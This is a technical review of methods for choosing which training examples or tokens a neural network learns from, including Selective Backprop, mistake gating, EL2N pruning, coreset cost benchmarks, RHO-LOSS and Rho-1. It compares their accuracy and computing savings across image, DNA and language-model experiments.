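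| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours, free selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| Selective Backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 77.2 |

On a harder collection of tests, the differences were small and mostly within the variation between runs. Neither Selective Backprop nor RHO loss improved the loss on unseen text from any of three datasets. The column that leaves out selection time is the most informative, because it shows whether the methods choose better examples, regardless of how long they take to choose them. With selection time included, the run would have taken about 1.7 times as long for Selective Backprop and 5.3 times as long for RHO loss, so the extra time would have been hard to justify for a small gain.

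These experiments used one modest-sized model, trained on each passage at most once, so they do not contradict the gains in object detection, where the imbalance is extreme, or on the house-number images, which are highly redundant and which the network trains on many times.

### Mistake gating

Pache and van Rossum, two researchers at the University of Nottingham, returned to the perceptron's rule for networks with several layers in *Lazy learning* (2023) and *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning* (2026). They started from biology. Changing the connections between brain cells uses energy, and in one experiment they cite, starved flies died 20% sooner if they had first learned to avoid something unpleasant. People also produce a distinctive electrical brain signal after an error.

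The 2026 study compares two rules. Pure mistake gating updates the network only when it misclassifies the current example. Memorised mistake gating also updates on examples that the network now gets right but has misclassified before. To track this, the software stores one yes-or-no flag per example and never resets it.

The main experiments trained a small network on MNIST, one image at a time. Memorised gating reached the same test accuracy as ordinary training with 50% to 80% fewer updates, though it usually needed at least as many forward passes. Its updates were larger on average, because mistakes give larger gradients, but the total change to the weights over the run was smaller.

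Pure gating used even fewer updates and quickly reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy was unreliable. At low learning rates it never reached the highest targets, such as 97%. In the 2023 experiments, networks with pure gating did not reach 97.5% within 50 epochs, while ordinary training did.

Pache and van Rossum attribute this to the margin. Pure gating stops training on an example as soon as it is on the correct side of the boundary, so the boundary ends up close to the training images, and a slightly different image can fall on the wrong side. Higher learning rates help because each update overshoots the boundary. A hinge loss would also add a margin, but someone would have to choose its size, which memorised gating doesn't require. Past mistakes tend to lie near the boundary, and continuing to train on them pushes the boundary further from them.

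Pache and van Rossum used memorised gating to train networks to 98% test accuracy on random subsets of EMNIST, a set of 240,000 handwritten digits. The number of different examples used for at least one update grew roughly as the size of the subset to the power 0.51, so a subset four times as large needed only about twice as many. At a lower learning rate the power was 0.67. The number of updates barely changed with subset size, staying at about 12% of the usual number.

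The perceptron's limit on mistakes is one possible reason for the slow growth. That limit depends on the margin and not on the number of examples, although a larger dataset usually includes some examples closer to the boundary. Slow growth would be useful to a system that stores examples and replays them later, because the system would need to store only the examples it got wrong.

On CIFAR-10, memorised gating saved nothing when the network started from scratch. The network misclassified almost every image in the first epochs, so almost every image got a flag that the software never removed. The same happens on MNIST at very low learning rates, where the network's accuracy stays near chance throughout its first pass. The rule cannot distinguish hard images from images that came up before the network had learned anything.

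Memorised gating saved updates again when the network had already been trained on some of the categories. Pache and van Rossum trained a large image classifier on seven of CIFAR-10's ten categories, then added the other three. With the earlier layers frozen, gating learned the new categories with about half the usual updates, and accuracy after each epoch was almost the same as with ordinary training. The savings were larger for the old categories. When they expanded the dataset to 500,000 images by mirroring and cropping, and trained only the last part of the network, gating used about 56,000 different images to reach 85% accuracy on the new categories. The number of images needed grew as the dataset size raised to a power between 0.57 and 0.72, depending on how much of the network they froze.

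In 2023, Pache and van Rossum had also found that a network of 1,000 hidden units reached 99.2% accuracy on EMNIST 7.6 times as fast with memorised gating. They trained on one image at a time, whereas most training uses batches. In a batch, the software can skip the update only if no image needs one. If a network gets 98% of images right, a batch of 128 has no mistakes only about 8% of the time. The software would have to collect the mistakes into new batches, as Selective Backprop does, and a second forward pass on those batches would reduce the saving.

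## Removing easy examples from a dataset

Selective Backprop checks every image again in each epoch, so an image it skips in one epoch can be used in a later one. In the original form of data pruning, researchers score every training example for difficulty, permanently delete the easiest ones, and train a new network from scratch on the rest. Pruning therefore works only if the new network can learn the same patterns from the remaining examples.

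### Forgetting events, GraNd and EL2N

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) scores images by counting forgetting events, in which the network goes from classifying an image correctly to misclassifying it. Whenever an image appears in a batch, the software records whether the network classifies it correctly. If the record over eight epochs is wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, the network has forgotten the image twice. An image that the network classifies correctly from the second epoch onwards scores zero. An image that it never classifies correctly also scores zero, so the software has to move such images to the hard end of the ranking separately.

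The networks learned a large share of the CIFAR images and never forgot them. A new network trained without those images was about as accurate as one trained on the full dataset. But the counts of how often each image is forgotten build up slowly, and in a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 the ranking based on them settled only after about 75 epochs.

Paul and colleagues wanted a score that needs only the first few epochs, and proposed two:

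GraNd score = average length of the example's gradient

EL2N score = average length of (predicted probabilities − one-hot target)

Both averages are over several networks with different random starting parameters. The EL2N score is the length of the logit gradient, so it leaves out the Jacobian. The logit gradients for the two earlier predictions, which gave "dog" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.1, have lengths of 0.013 and 1.12.

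Pruning with EL2N takes four steps:

1. Train ten networks for about 20 epochs each.
2. Compute the length of each network's error on every image, and average the ten lengths.
3. Delete the images with the lowest averages.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Paul and colleagues could delete half of CIFAR-10 this way and slightly improve the test accuracy. On CIFAR-100 they could delete a quarter and lose at most about one percentage point. But scoring the examples meant first training ten networks on the full dataset for 20 epochs each. Those 200 epochs are as long as an ordinary CIFAR-10 run, so the method saves time only if several later networks are trained on the pruned dataset. In 2023, Andreas Kirsch reproduced the EL2N results but not the success with GraNd scores from untrained networks.

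Reusing a pruned dataset makes sense only if the same images are hard for different networks. Paul and colleagues found that scores from one architecture could be used to prune data for another, and concluded that difficulty is a property of the dataset. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, got a weaker result for pretrained classifiers fine-tuned on eye scans and bird photographs. They ranked the images by an estimate of how quickly a network forgot each one, then compared the rankings from different runs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.59 for two runs of the same architecture. On the eye scans, it was only 0.30 between two different architectures.

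Daga and Ramu also sampled the quickly forgotten images more often during training, up to 28 times as often as others. None of their 48 comparisons showed a reliable gain over uniform sampling, but with three runs per setting they could have detected only differences of about four percentage points or more.

### Beating the power law

A network's test error usually falls as a power of the size of the dataset. If the error is proportional to N^(−0.25), for example, where N is the number of training examples, halving it takes 16 times as much data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* that pruning with a good difficulty score can make the error fall faster than a power law, provided that researchers delete a larger share of the data as the dataset grows.

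A one-dimensional example shows why this is possible. Suppose each example is a random number between 0 and 1, labelled "above" or "below" according to an unknown threshold. With 1,000 examples, the labels show that the threshold lies between two neighbouring numbers, which are about 0.002 apart on average. These two examples are the hardest in the dataset, and deleting the other 998 loses no information about the threshold. With 10,000 examples, the gap shrinks to about 0.0002 and the error falls tenfold, but two examples are still enough.

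Hard examples are less useful when data are scarce. Suppose that each input has 1,000 features drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that one direction determines the category. A simple classifier can estimate that direction by reversing the signs of the examples in the negative category and then averaging all 100 examples. The table shows the results when the 100 examples come from different parts of a large pool.

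| Source of the 100 examples | Average distance from the boundary | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tenth | 0.06 | 49% |
| Whole pool | 0.80 | 42% |
| Easiest tenth | 2.06 | 32% |

In all three cases, the average contains a random part of length about 3.2, because 100 examples are too few to cancel the noise in 1,000 features. The length of the useful part equals the examples' average distance from the boundary, so the easiest examples, which lie farthest from it, give the most accurate direction. Sorscher and colleagues therefore recommended keeping hard examples when data are plentiful and easy ones when data are scarce.

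Both calculations assume that the scorer already knows where the boundary is. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) removes this assumption for linear classifiers. In its setting, a researcher has a pool of unlabelled examples and can label only some of them. She labels a random share, trains a first classifier on it, and uses that classifier to choose which other examples to label. She then trains the final classifier on everything she labelled.

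The final error is lowest when a moderate part of the labelling budget goes to the first classifier. If too little does, the classifier chooses badly, and if too much does, few labels are left for the examples it chooses. Cui and Lu found the same pattern when they trained classifiers to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays.

With as many examples as features, keeping easy examples consistently gave worse results than keeping hard ones. Keeping easy examples did better only when the selection method was given the true boundary. A first classifier trained on few labels points in a partly wrong direction, and the examples it finds easiest push the final classifier in that direction too. The advice to keep easy examples in a small dataset therefore suits researchers who have another source of good difficulty scores, such as a model trained on other data.

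### Mislabelled images and rare ones

Networks trained on part of CIFAR-10 can do better without the very hardest images, even though the dataset has few wrong labels. Paul and colleagues sorted the images by EL2N score and trained networks on 40% of them at a time, starting with the easiest and sliding the window towards the hardest. Accuracy rose until the window reached the very hardest images. The best window left out about 500 of these, or 1% of the dataset. When the researchers replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, the best window left out more of the hardest images.

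Mislabelled examples score highly partly because of how the score is calculated. Suppose someone labels a picture of a dog "cat", and a good network gives "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.02. The errors on those two answers are 0.95 and −0.98, so the score is about 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.41. A strange but correctly labelled picture, for which the network spreads its probabilities over many answers, scores around 1. The more accurate the network is, the more reliably wrong labels rank at the top.

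Deleting the top of the ranking would remove mistakes, but it would also remove photographs with odd angles or unusual backgrounds, which Paul and colleagues found there too. Some of these may be the only pictures of their kind in the dataset. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which defined memorisation by the effect of removing one example, explains why a network may need them.

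Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, some common and some rare. Suppose that 10,000 rare types of image each have a frequency of 1 in 50,000, so together they make up 20% of all images. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 37% of the rare types appear exactly once by chance, and these types account for about 7% of new images. The network can classify that 7% correctly only if it learns the label of each type's single training example, which it cannot infer from the other examples. If training ignores isolated examples, the error may rise by up to 7 percentage points.

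Memorising a wrong label usually harms predictions only on the few new images that resemble the mislabelled one. A single example is not enough to distinguish a rare type from a mistake, so memorising both can be better than ignoring both, depending on how many rare types the data contain. If nearly all the isolated examples are errors, it is better to ignore them.

EL2N doesn't separate the two kinds of example either. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between their scores and memorisation scores on CIFAR-100. Pleiss and colleagues look for mislabelled examples by tracking the margin during training. The margin is the logit of the given label minus the highest other logit. If a dog is mislabelled, the correctly labelled dogs push its margin down, so its average over the run is unusually low. RHO loss, one of the methods Kaddour and colleagues tested, is also meant to avoid mislabelled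 examples.

### When to keep hard examples and when to keep easy ones

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) combines difficulty and wrong labels in one mathematical model. The inputs are again random numbers, and a linear rule determines the correct category of each. A second linear rule, the generator, labels the training data, and some of its labels may be wrong. An example counts as hard if it lies close to the boundary of a third linear rule, the pruner.

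The quality of the generator is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. A cosine of 1 means every label is correct. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, so the generator mislabels 26/180, or 14%, of examples. The quality of the pruner is defined in the same way. The learner fits a linear classifier to the examples the pruner keeps, using squared error and a small penalty on large weights.

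Dohmatob and colleagues derived exact formulas for the test error when the numbers of examples and features are both very large. They then fixed the share of examples to keep and worked out which ones give the lowest error when there are many examples per feature. Keeping the hardest examples is best if the generator and the pruner are both nearly perfect, but keeping the easiest is best if only the pruner is.

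Wrong labels explain the difference, because they are concentrated near the boundary. With a generator of quality 0.9, 42% of examples at a distance of 0.1 from the true boundary have the wrong label, compared with 0.1% at a distance of 1.5. Keeping the easiest examples therefore removes nearly all the wrong labels, while keeping the hardest increases their share of the dataset.

This theorem compares only strategies that keep the same number of examples, so it doesn't show whether deleting examples is better than keeping them all. Dohmatob and colleagues calculated and simulated the error for small and large datasets with good and poor generators. A small set of hard examples beat the full dataset only when the dataset was large and the labels were correct. In the other three cases, keeping every example gave the lowest error.

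They also tested the theory on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. One network, trained on some or all of ImageNet, labelled the photographs and scored their difficulty, and a new network then trained on the selected ones. Keeping easy photographs worked better when the first network had trained on 160,000 photographs, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on all 1.2 million. This fits the theory, but a first network trained on more data gives both better labels and better difficulty scores, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

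Dohmatob and colleagues then used the theory to explain a disagreement about fine-tuning language models. In 2025, LIMO (Yixin Ye and colleagues) and s1 (Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues) showed that a small set of carefully chosen, difficult problems with worked solutions can greatly improve a model's mathematical reasoning. In the figures that Dohmatob and colleagues collected, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 16.5% of the 2024 AIME problems before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on 59,000 examples raised this to 53.3%, while fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples chosen from those 59,000 raised it to 56.7%.

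On the hardest AIME questions, however, Sun and colleagues found that more data generally helped:

| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy on the hardest questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% |
| 114,000 | 47.9% |
| 1 million | 64.9% |

Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the original model is a strong generator for typical problems, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it, but that it is a weak generator for the hardest problems and needs more data there.

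This explanation fits the results only loosely. In the theory, the generator is whatever labels the training data. In LIMO and s1, a different and stronger model wrote the solutions, as the paper notes, so their quality does not depend on how good the original model is. The rows of the table also come from different collections, which may be why 114,000 examples did worse than 10,000. The model had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of text, and the linear theory has no equivalent of pretraining.

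If a network needs hard examples with correct labels, generating them may be more efficient than searching for them. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers entirely on pictures from a diffusion model. Whenever the classifier stopped improving, they steered the diffusion model towards pictures of a given category that the classifier was uncertain about, and added these to the training set. On ImageNet, they achieved better accuracy than earlier work with an eighth as many generated pictures and 30% fewer training steps. They kept the earlier, easier pictures in the training set.

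### Counting the time spent on selection

Most studies of pruning compare networks trained on subsets of equal size and leave out the time taken to choose the subsets. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) includes that time. It compares 11 ways of choosing a subset (also called a coreset) on four image datasets, with selection and training timed on one machine. Each method could use whichever subset size and number of epochs worked best within a given time limit.

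The comparison covered eight budgets each for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 categories. Simple strategies that don't score examples did best in all sixteen cases. Training on the full dataset for fewer epochs was best in eight, drawing a fresh random subset in each epoch was best in six, and a fixed random subset with equal numbers from each category was best at the two smallest budgets. These strategies beat the best scoring-based method within the budget by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

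Timing errors could reverse the smallest margins. When Liu and Han varied each measured time at random by up to 10%, a scoring method won at least one comparison in 17% of the simulations for CIFAR-10 and 9% for Tiny ImageNet, but never won most of the comparisons.

They also compared the methods on ImageNet with a budget of about 17 hours:

| Strategy | Share of data | Epochs | Hours selecting | Hours training | Accuracy |
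|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 100% | 44 | 0 | 17.1 | 66.2% |
| Random subset | 70% | 63 | 0 | 17.4 | 65.8% |
| Herding | 50% | 59 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 64.1% |
| Forgetting events | 50% | 64 | 4.6 | 12.8 | 63.2% |
| EL2N | 50% | 40 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 61.3% |

Herding chooses images whose average internal representation in the network is close to the average for their category. The last two rows come from single runs.

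Deleting more images does not make selection much faster, because the software has to score the whole dataset before deleting any. On all four datasets, at least 95% of the time that herding took to select a subset did not depend on the subset's size. On Tiny ImageNet, training on a tenth of the data selected by herding gave results 3.9 percentage points better than training on a random tenth. A random 14% of the data would have matched those results, and the time spent on selection was enough to train on 30%.

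Liu and Han reran the sixteen comparisons with herding's selection time set to zero, and herding still won none. Reusing a subset to train many networks spreads the selection time across them, but a random subset saves just as much training time.

Keeping only the hardest images can also greatly reduce accuracy. Networks trained on the 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images) with the highest EL2N scores reached 14.98% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. The worst of 30 random subsets of that size reached 55.52%. Liu and Han computed the EL2N scores after one epoch, earlier than Paul and colleagues recommend. With scores from epoch 20, accuracy rose to 32%, compared with 62% for random subsets in the same test.

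Paul and colleagues had seen accuracy drop sharply when they deleted most of the data, and suspected that keeping only the hardest images left out whole groups of ordinary ones. Liu and Han ranked the images in each ImageNet category by their distance from the category's centre, and found that 48% of the images selected using EL2N came from the most distant fifth, which supports this suspicion. A network trained on these images sees a disproportionate number of untypical dogs, and then has to recognise typical ones.

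Difficulty scores work much better at selecting larger subsets. When Liu and Han kept at least half of each dataset, selecting examples by forgetting events often gave the most accurate networks. The differences between methods were small, though, and on the larger sets of ordinary photographs most methods reached over 90% of the accuracy of full-dataset training with 70% of the data. The early results on CIFAR were therefore real, but they came from the range where the choice of method matters least.

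The benchmark covers only small image classifiers and methods that choose a subset once. It leaves out Sorscher and colleagues' scoring method and the cost of labelling, which can be far higher than the cost of computing when several doctors have to examine each image, as with X-rays.

### Pruning during training

Dynamic pruning updates the choice of examples as the network learns. It can avoid the two main drawbacks of choosing a subset once, since ordinary training may produce the scores without extra computation, and the network can learn from an example before the software drops it.

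InfoBatch, which Qin and colleagues published in 2024, stores each image's loss from the last time the network trained on it. In each epoch, it randomly skips some of the images with below-average loss and scales up the gradients of the rest of that group to compensate. If it skips half of the group, it doubles the gradients of the other half. This is a form of importance sampling. In the last epochs, InfoBatch trains on the full dataset.

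*LACS* (Choi, 2026) proposes a different rule and compares it with InfoBatch. The rule skips an image if the highest probability that the network gives to any answer, right or wrong, is above a threshold that depends on the rest of the batch. With the paper's illustrative settings, if 30% of a batch has a top probability of 0.7 and the rest 0.5, the threshold is 0.65 and LACS skips the first group. If the first group makes up 70% of the batch instead, the threshold rises to 0.73 and LACS skips nothing.

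On CIFAR-10, Choi measured how many images went through the backward pass in 50 epochs:

| Method | Images in the backward pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.50 million | 89.8% |
| InfoBatch | 2.03 million | 89.8% |
| InfoBatch, stronger pruning | 1.78 million | 89.1% |
| LACS | 1.78 million | 89.8% |

In a separate test with five runs per method, skipping the same number of images at random gave an accuracy 1.2 percentage points lower than LACS, so the choice of images mattered. Most of the images LACS skipped were easy, and the model was confidently wrong on only about 2% of them.

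LACS was still slower than ordinary training, taking 397 seconds compared with 313. Like Selective Backprop, it runs a second forward pass on the images it selects. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, LACS saves computation only when it keeps fewer than two thirds of the images, and here it kept 71%. InfoBatch needs no extra pass because it uses stored losses. It was faster than LACS, but it skipped only 19% of the backward passes before accuracy began to fall.

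The largest reported savings come from language models for DNA, which learn to predict hidden or upcoming pieces of a genetic sequence. Satter, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Pruning DNA Sequence*, recorded how many pieces of each sequence the model predicted correctly during training. At the end of every epoch, they permanently deleted the sequences on which the model's accuracy had reached a fixed threshold. The scores came from the training pass, so they took almost no extra computing.

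They tested the method by pretraining a model with 117 million parameters on 32 million sequences from many species, with 47 epochs planned. They then fine-tuned the model on two collections of tasks, such as recognising functional parts of the genome. The scores below are correlations between predictions and correct answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Pretraining | Sequence processing saved | First collection | Second collection |
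|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences | 0% | 71.6 | 69.8 |
| Delete sequences at 20% accuracy or more | 77% | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| Delete sequences at random | 77% | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Delete sequences at 0% accuracy | 55% | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| InfoBatch, stronger pruning | 29% | 39.4 | 48.3 |
| No pretraining | 100% | 60.6 | 47.1 |

Deleting easy sequences clearly beat deleting random or hard ones, and cut computing time from 1,012 GPU hours to 226. With milder pruning, some models scored slightly higher than with all the data, by up to 1.2 points. The standard deviation between repeated runs was up to 0.6, so the largest gain among many comparisons is weak evidence of a real improvement. InfoBatch did badly, and at 29% savings its model scored lower on the first collection than one with no pretraining.

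The sequences that Satter and colleagues deleted were easy only compared with the others. At a threshold of 20%, the model may still get four out of five hidden pieces wrong. Much of DNA may be unpredictable from its surroundings, in which case the model can have a high loss on a sequence and still have little left to learn from it.

The most striking result came from a small model that reads DNA one letter at a time. The same threshold saved 96% of the processing, and the final score was 76.1, compared with 77.0 for full pretraining and 73.3 for no pretraining. The simpler explanation is that this run was close to a single pass over the whole corpus. DNA has four letters, so guessing is right about a quarter of the time, which is already above the threshold. Nearly every sequence would therefore have qualified for deletion after the first epoch, and one epoch out of the planned 28 is 3.6%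 of the processing. The random comparison, which saw 4% of the corpus 28 times, scored 74.8.

In Liu and Han's comparisons, training on all the data for fewer epochs was most often the best strategy. Satter and colleagues did not include it as a separate baseline for their larger model, whose pruned run did as much processing as about 11 full epochs. Without an 11-epoch run on all the sequences, with a learning rate that falls to zero by the end, their results cannot show how much of the saving comes from deleting easy sequences and how much from the original schedule being longer than necessary. Their method also needs one complete epoch before it can delete anything, so it cannot help when a model is trained for only one epoch.

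## Choosing documents and tokens for language models

Language model pretraining usually uses each passage only once, so there is no loss history to guide selection, and a single high loss is hard to interpret.

*Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a farm with 35 hens and 12 pigs. The sentence ends with the total, 47 animals, but a timestamp and a username from a web page interrupt it. A weak model may give a low probability to the timestamp, the username and the total. More training can teach it to add up the animals, but not to guess the username.

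### Reducible loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed a way to tell the two kinds of high loss apart. They wanted to train on whichever example would most reduce the loss on held-out data, meaning data set aside from training. Trying each candidate in turn would take far too long, but probability theory offers a shortcut. Let E be the correct answer for the example and H the correct answers for the held-out data. The probability of both together can be written in two ways:

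P(E) × P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln P(H given E) − ln P(H) = ln P(E given H) − ln P(E)

The left side is the amount by which learning the example lowers the loss on the held-out data. The right side is the example's loss now, minus its loss after the model has learned the held-out data. An example therefore helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help to predict the example. This leads to a simple score:

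reducible loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

The reference model is a second model trained on the held-out data. The table applies the formula to three tokens.

| Token | Current model's probability | Current loss | Reference model's probability | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned: "America" after "the United States of" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
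| Learnable: the total number of animals | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.53 |
| Random: one character of a parcel-tracking code | 1/36 | 3.58 | 1/36 | 3.58 | 0 |

Ranking by loss would put the random character first. Reducible loss is highest for the total and close to zero for the other two.

The selection method, RHO-LOSS, has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on held-out data.
2. Record its loss on every training example.
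3. At each training step, draw ten times as many examples as the batch needs and compute the current model's loss on each.
4. Subtract the recorded losses and train on the tenth of the examples with the largest differences.

The derivation assumes that the learner updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, but neural networks do not. The reference model is also small and never sees the training data. Mindermann and colleagues compared the practical score's ranking with that of the most faithful version they could compute, which retrained five networks after every step. On handwritten digits with some wrong labels, the rank correlation was 0.51, so the practical score is only a rough approximation.

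It still worked much better than ranking by loss when labels were wrong. The table gives final accuracies. Clothing-1M is a set of a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabelled.

| Dataset | Uniform | Highest loss | Gradient length, reweighted | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% random labels | 85% | 28% | 84% | 91% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 70% | 72% |

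Reweighted importance sampling stayed close to uniform sampling, as expected, because reweighting leaves the average influence of a wrong label unchanged. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS reached 69% accuracy in 2 epochs, while uniform sampling needed 30 epochs.

Counting epochs leaves out the time spent selecting examples. If a forward pass takes a third of the time of a full training step, scoring ten candidates for each one used takes 3.3 times as long as the training. Mindermann and colleagues argue that extra machines can do the scoring in parallel. They also calculate that, on Clothing-1M, RHO loss needed 2.7 times less computation than uniform sampling to reach the same peak accuracy, including the computation for training the reference model. In equal-compute tests by Kaddour and colleagues, RHO loss did not beat ordinary training of a small BERT, even though they didn't count the time for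 training the reference model or running it over the training set.

Reducible loss also gives low scores to rare examples. In one experiment, 80% of the images came from 20 of CIFAR-100's categories. Selection by loss favoured the rare categories, while RHO-LOSS chose slightly fewer images from them than uniform sampling did. Mindermann and colleagues count this as an advantage, because rare categories contribute little to the average test loss, but they warn that selection may affect performance on minority groups. A fact that appears in only one document also scores low, as a random code does, because held-out text cannot help to predict it. Yet Feldman's argument about rare subpopulations suggests that a model may need to memorise such facts.

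### Rho-1 and the choice of tokens

Fan and Jaggi (2023) applied the idea to whole passages of pretraining text in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, using a small model to estimate the part of the loss that cannot be reduced. Lin and Gou's group (not the group that designed the focal loss) applied it to individual tokens.

They first tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed during training. They took TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it on 15 billion more tokens of mathematical web pages, measuring its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion. Only 26% of the held-out tokens showed clear learning, meaning that their loss fell. The loss stayed low for 51%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. TinyLlama had already been trained on a great deal of text, so the share of easy tokens would be much lower for an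 untrained model.

Their method, Selective Language Modeling, produced a family of models called Rho-1:

1. Train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen collection of text.
2. For each token in the pretraining text, compute the excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Rank the tokens in each batch by excess loss and train only on the top 60% or 70%.

The formula is the same as in RHO-LOSS, but the reference model trains on text that resembles what the developers want the main model to be good at. Excess loss therefore favours tokens that are both learnable and typical of that text.

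The unselected tokens' losses are left out of the average, but the model still processes those tokens as context. It therefore has to run the whole forward pass and most of the backward pass, because the gradient from a selected token flows back through the tokens before it. Training on 60% of the tokens saves far less than 40% of the computation.

The accuracy gains were large. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests of mathematics and science, after 15 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

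| Model | Before | Ordinary continued pretraining | Selected tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 13.4% | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 52.0% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

In a test with 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, selection raised TinyLlama's average score over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points. The advantage in mathematics shrank after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to solve problems using computer programs. TinyLlama then averaged 56.9% with selection and 50.7% without it, while Mistral averaged 75.3% and 72.6%.

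Much of the gain probably came from the reference model's training data, half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics that the ordinary runs never used, some of it written by GPT models. Lin and colleagues also tried a reference model trained only on the same mathematical web pages as the main model. They filtered out noisy tokens using this reference model's loss on each token and its uncertainty about what came next. The average on six tests rose from 21.5% to 24.8%, a gain of 3.3 points, compared with 16.5 points when the reference model had trained on the curated data. The two experiments used different tests and scoring rules, so these figures only suggest how much of the gain came from removing noise and how much from steering the model towards the curated text.

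*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) tested Rho-1 on models trained from scratch. With 124 million parameters and a fixed computing budget, ordinary training averaged 38.52% on nine tests and Rho-1 38.53%. The paper's own method, also called ESLM, needs no reference model. It scores each token by either its loss or its entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. It first runs each passage through only the first layer or so of the model being trained and drops the passages with the lowest average scores. It then runs the full model on the rest and leaves the lowest-scoring tokens out of the loss. Each stage drops between 5% and 20%.

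ESLM averaged 39.0% to 39.4%, but the standard errors on individual tests were as high as 4.9 points, so a gain of less than one point is weak evidence. Bal and colleagues also calculated that ESLM needs fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary training to reach a given loss, 22.5% fewer in one comparison, but it took longer in practice. At 124 million parameters, ordinary training reached the target loss in 5.3 hours, while ESLM took 9.9 to 11.7 hours and Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as ESLM. Bal and colleagues attribute this to current hardware, which works fastest on complete blocks of numbers and is inefficient when selection leaves gaps in them.

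Other researchers have applied token selection to different kinds of training. *ssToken* (2025) applies it to fine-tuning and seeks a more practical alternative to reference models, while acknowledging that they bring substantial gains. In *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling*, Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges (2026) worked on models like BERT, whose training normally hides tokens at random. Hiding the tokens a model was most uncertain about raised the average GLUE score by 5%. Masked training suits selection better because the model predicts only a fraction of the tokens anyway.

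### Giving easy passages less weight

Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, gave some passages in a batch more weight in the update based on their losses, which ordinary training already computes. They used neither a reference model nor a loss history. This is a mild form of biased selection, since every passage keeps some weight.

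They first rescale the losses so that they run from −1 to 1, and then turn the rescaled loss h into a score s. They compared three rules:

| Rescaled loss h | LinUpper: the smaller of h + 1 and 1 | Quadratic: 1 − h² | Extremes: size of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (easiest) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 (hardest) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LinUpper gives less weight to easy passages and the same weight to every passage above the midpoint, however high its loss. Quadratic gives more weight to passages of medium difficulty, and Extremes gives more weight to the easiest and hardest passages.

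The weight of a passage is proportional to e^(s/r), where s is its LinUpper score. The setting r starts large, which makes the weights nearly equal, and shrinks during training. If half the batch scores 0 and the other half scores 1, then at r = 1 the easy passages, which score 0, get 0.54 times their usual weight and the others get 1.46 times. At r = 0.5 the figures are 0.24 and 1.76.

The theory behind LinUpper covers convex losses that one set of parameters can minimise all at once. After T steps of gradient descent on M passages, the remaining error is at most a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, plus the average over the steps of

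δ = sum of (1/M − w_i) × (loss of passage i − its lowest possible loss)

where w_i is the weight of passage i. Equal weights make δ zero. If four passages are 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1 above their lowest possible losses, and their weights are 0.12, 0.12, 0.38 and 0.38, then δ is −0.234 and the guarantee improves. The proof requires that no passage gets more than twice its equal share.

The bracket in this formula is close to the reducible loss, but a passage's lowest possible loss is unknown, so the rules use the whole loss. LinUpper's ceiling limits the damage from passages whose loss is high because they are noise.

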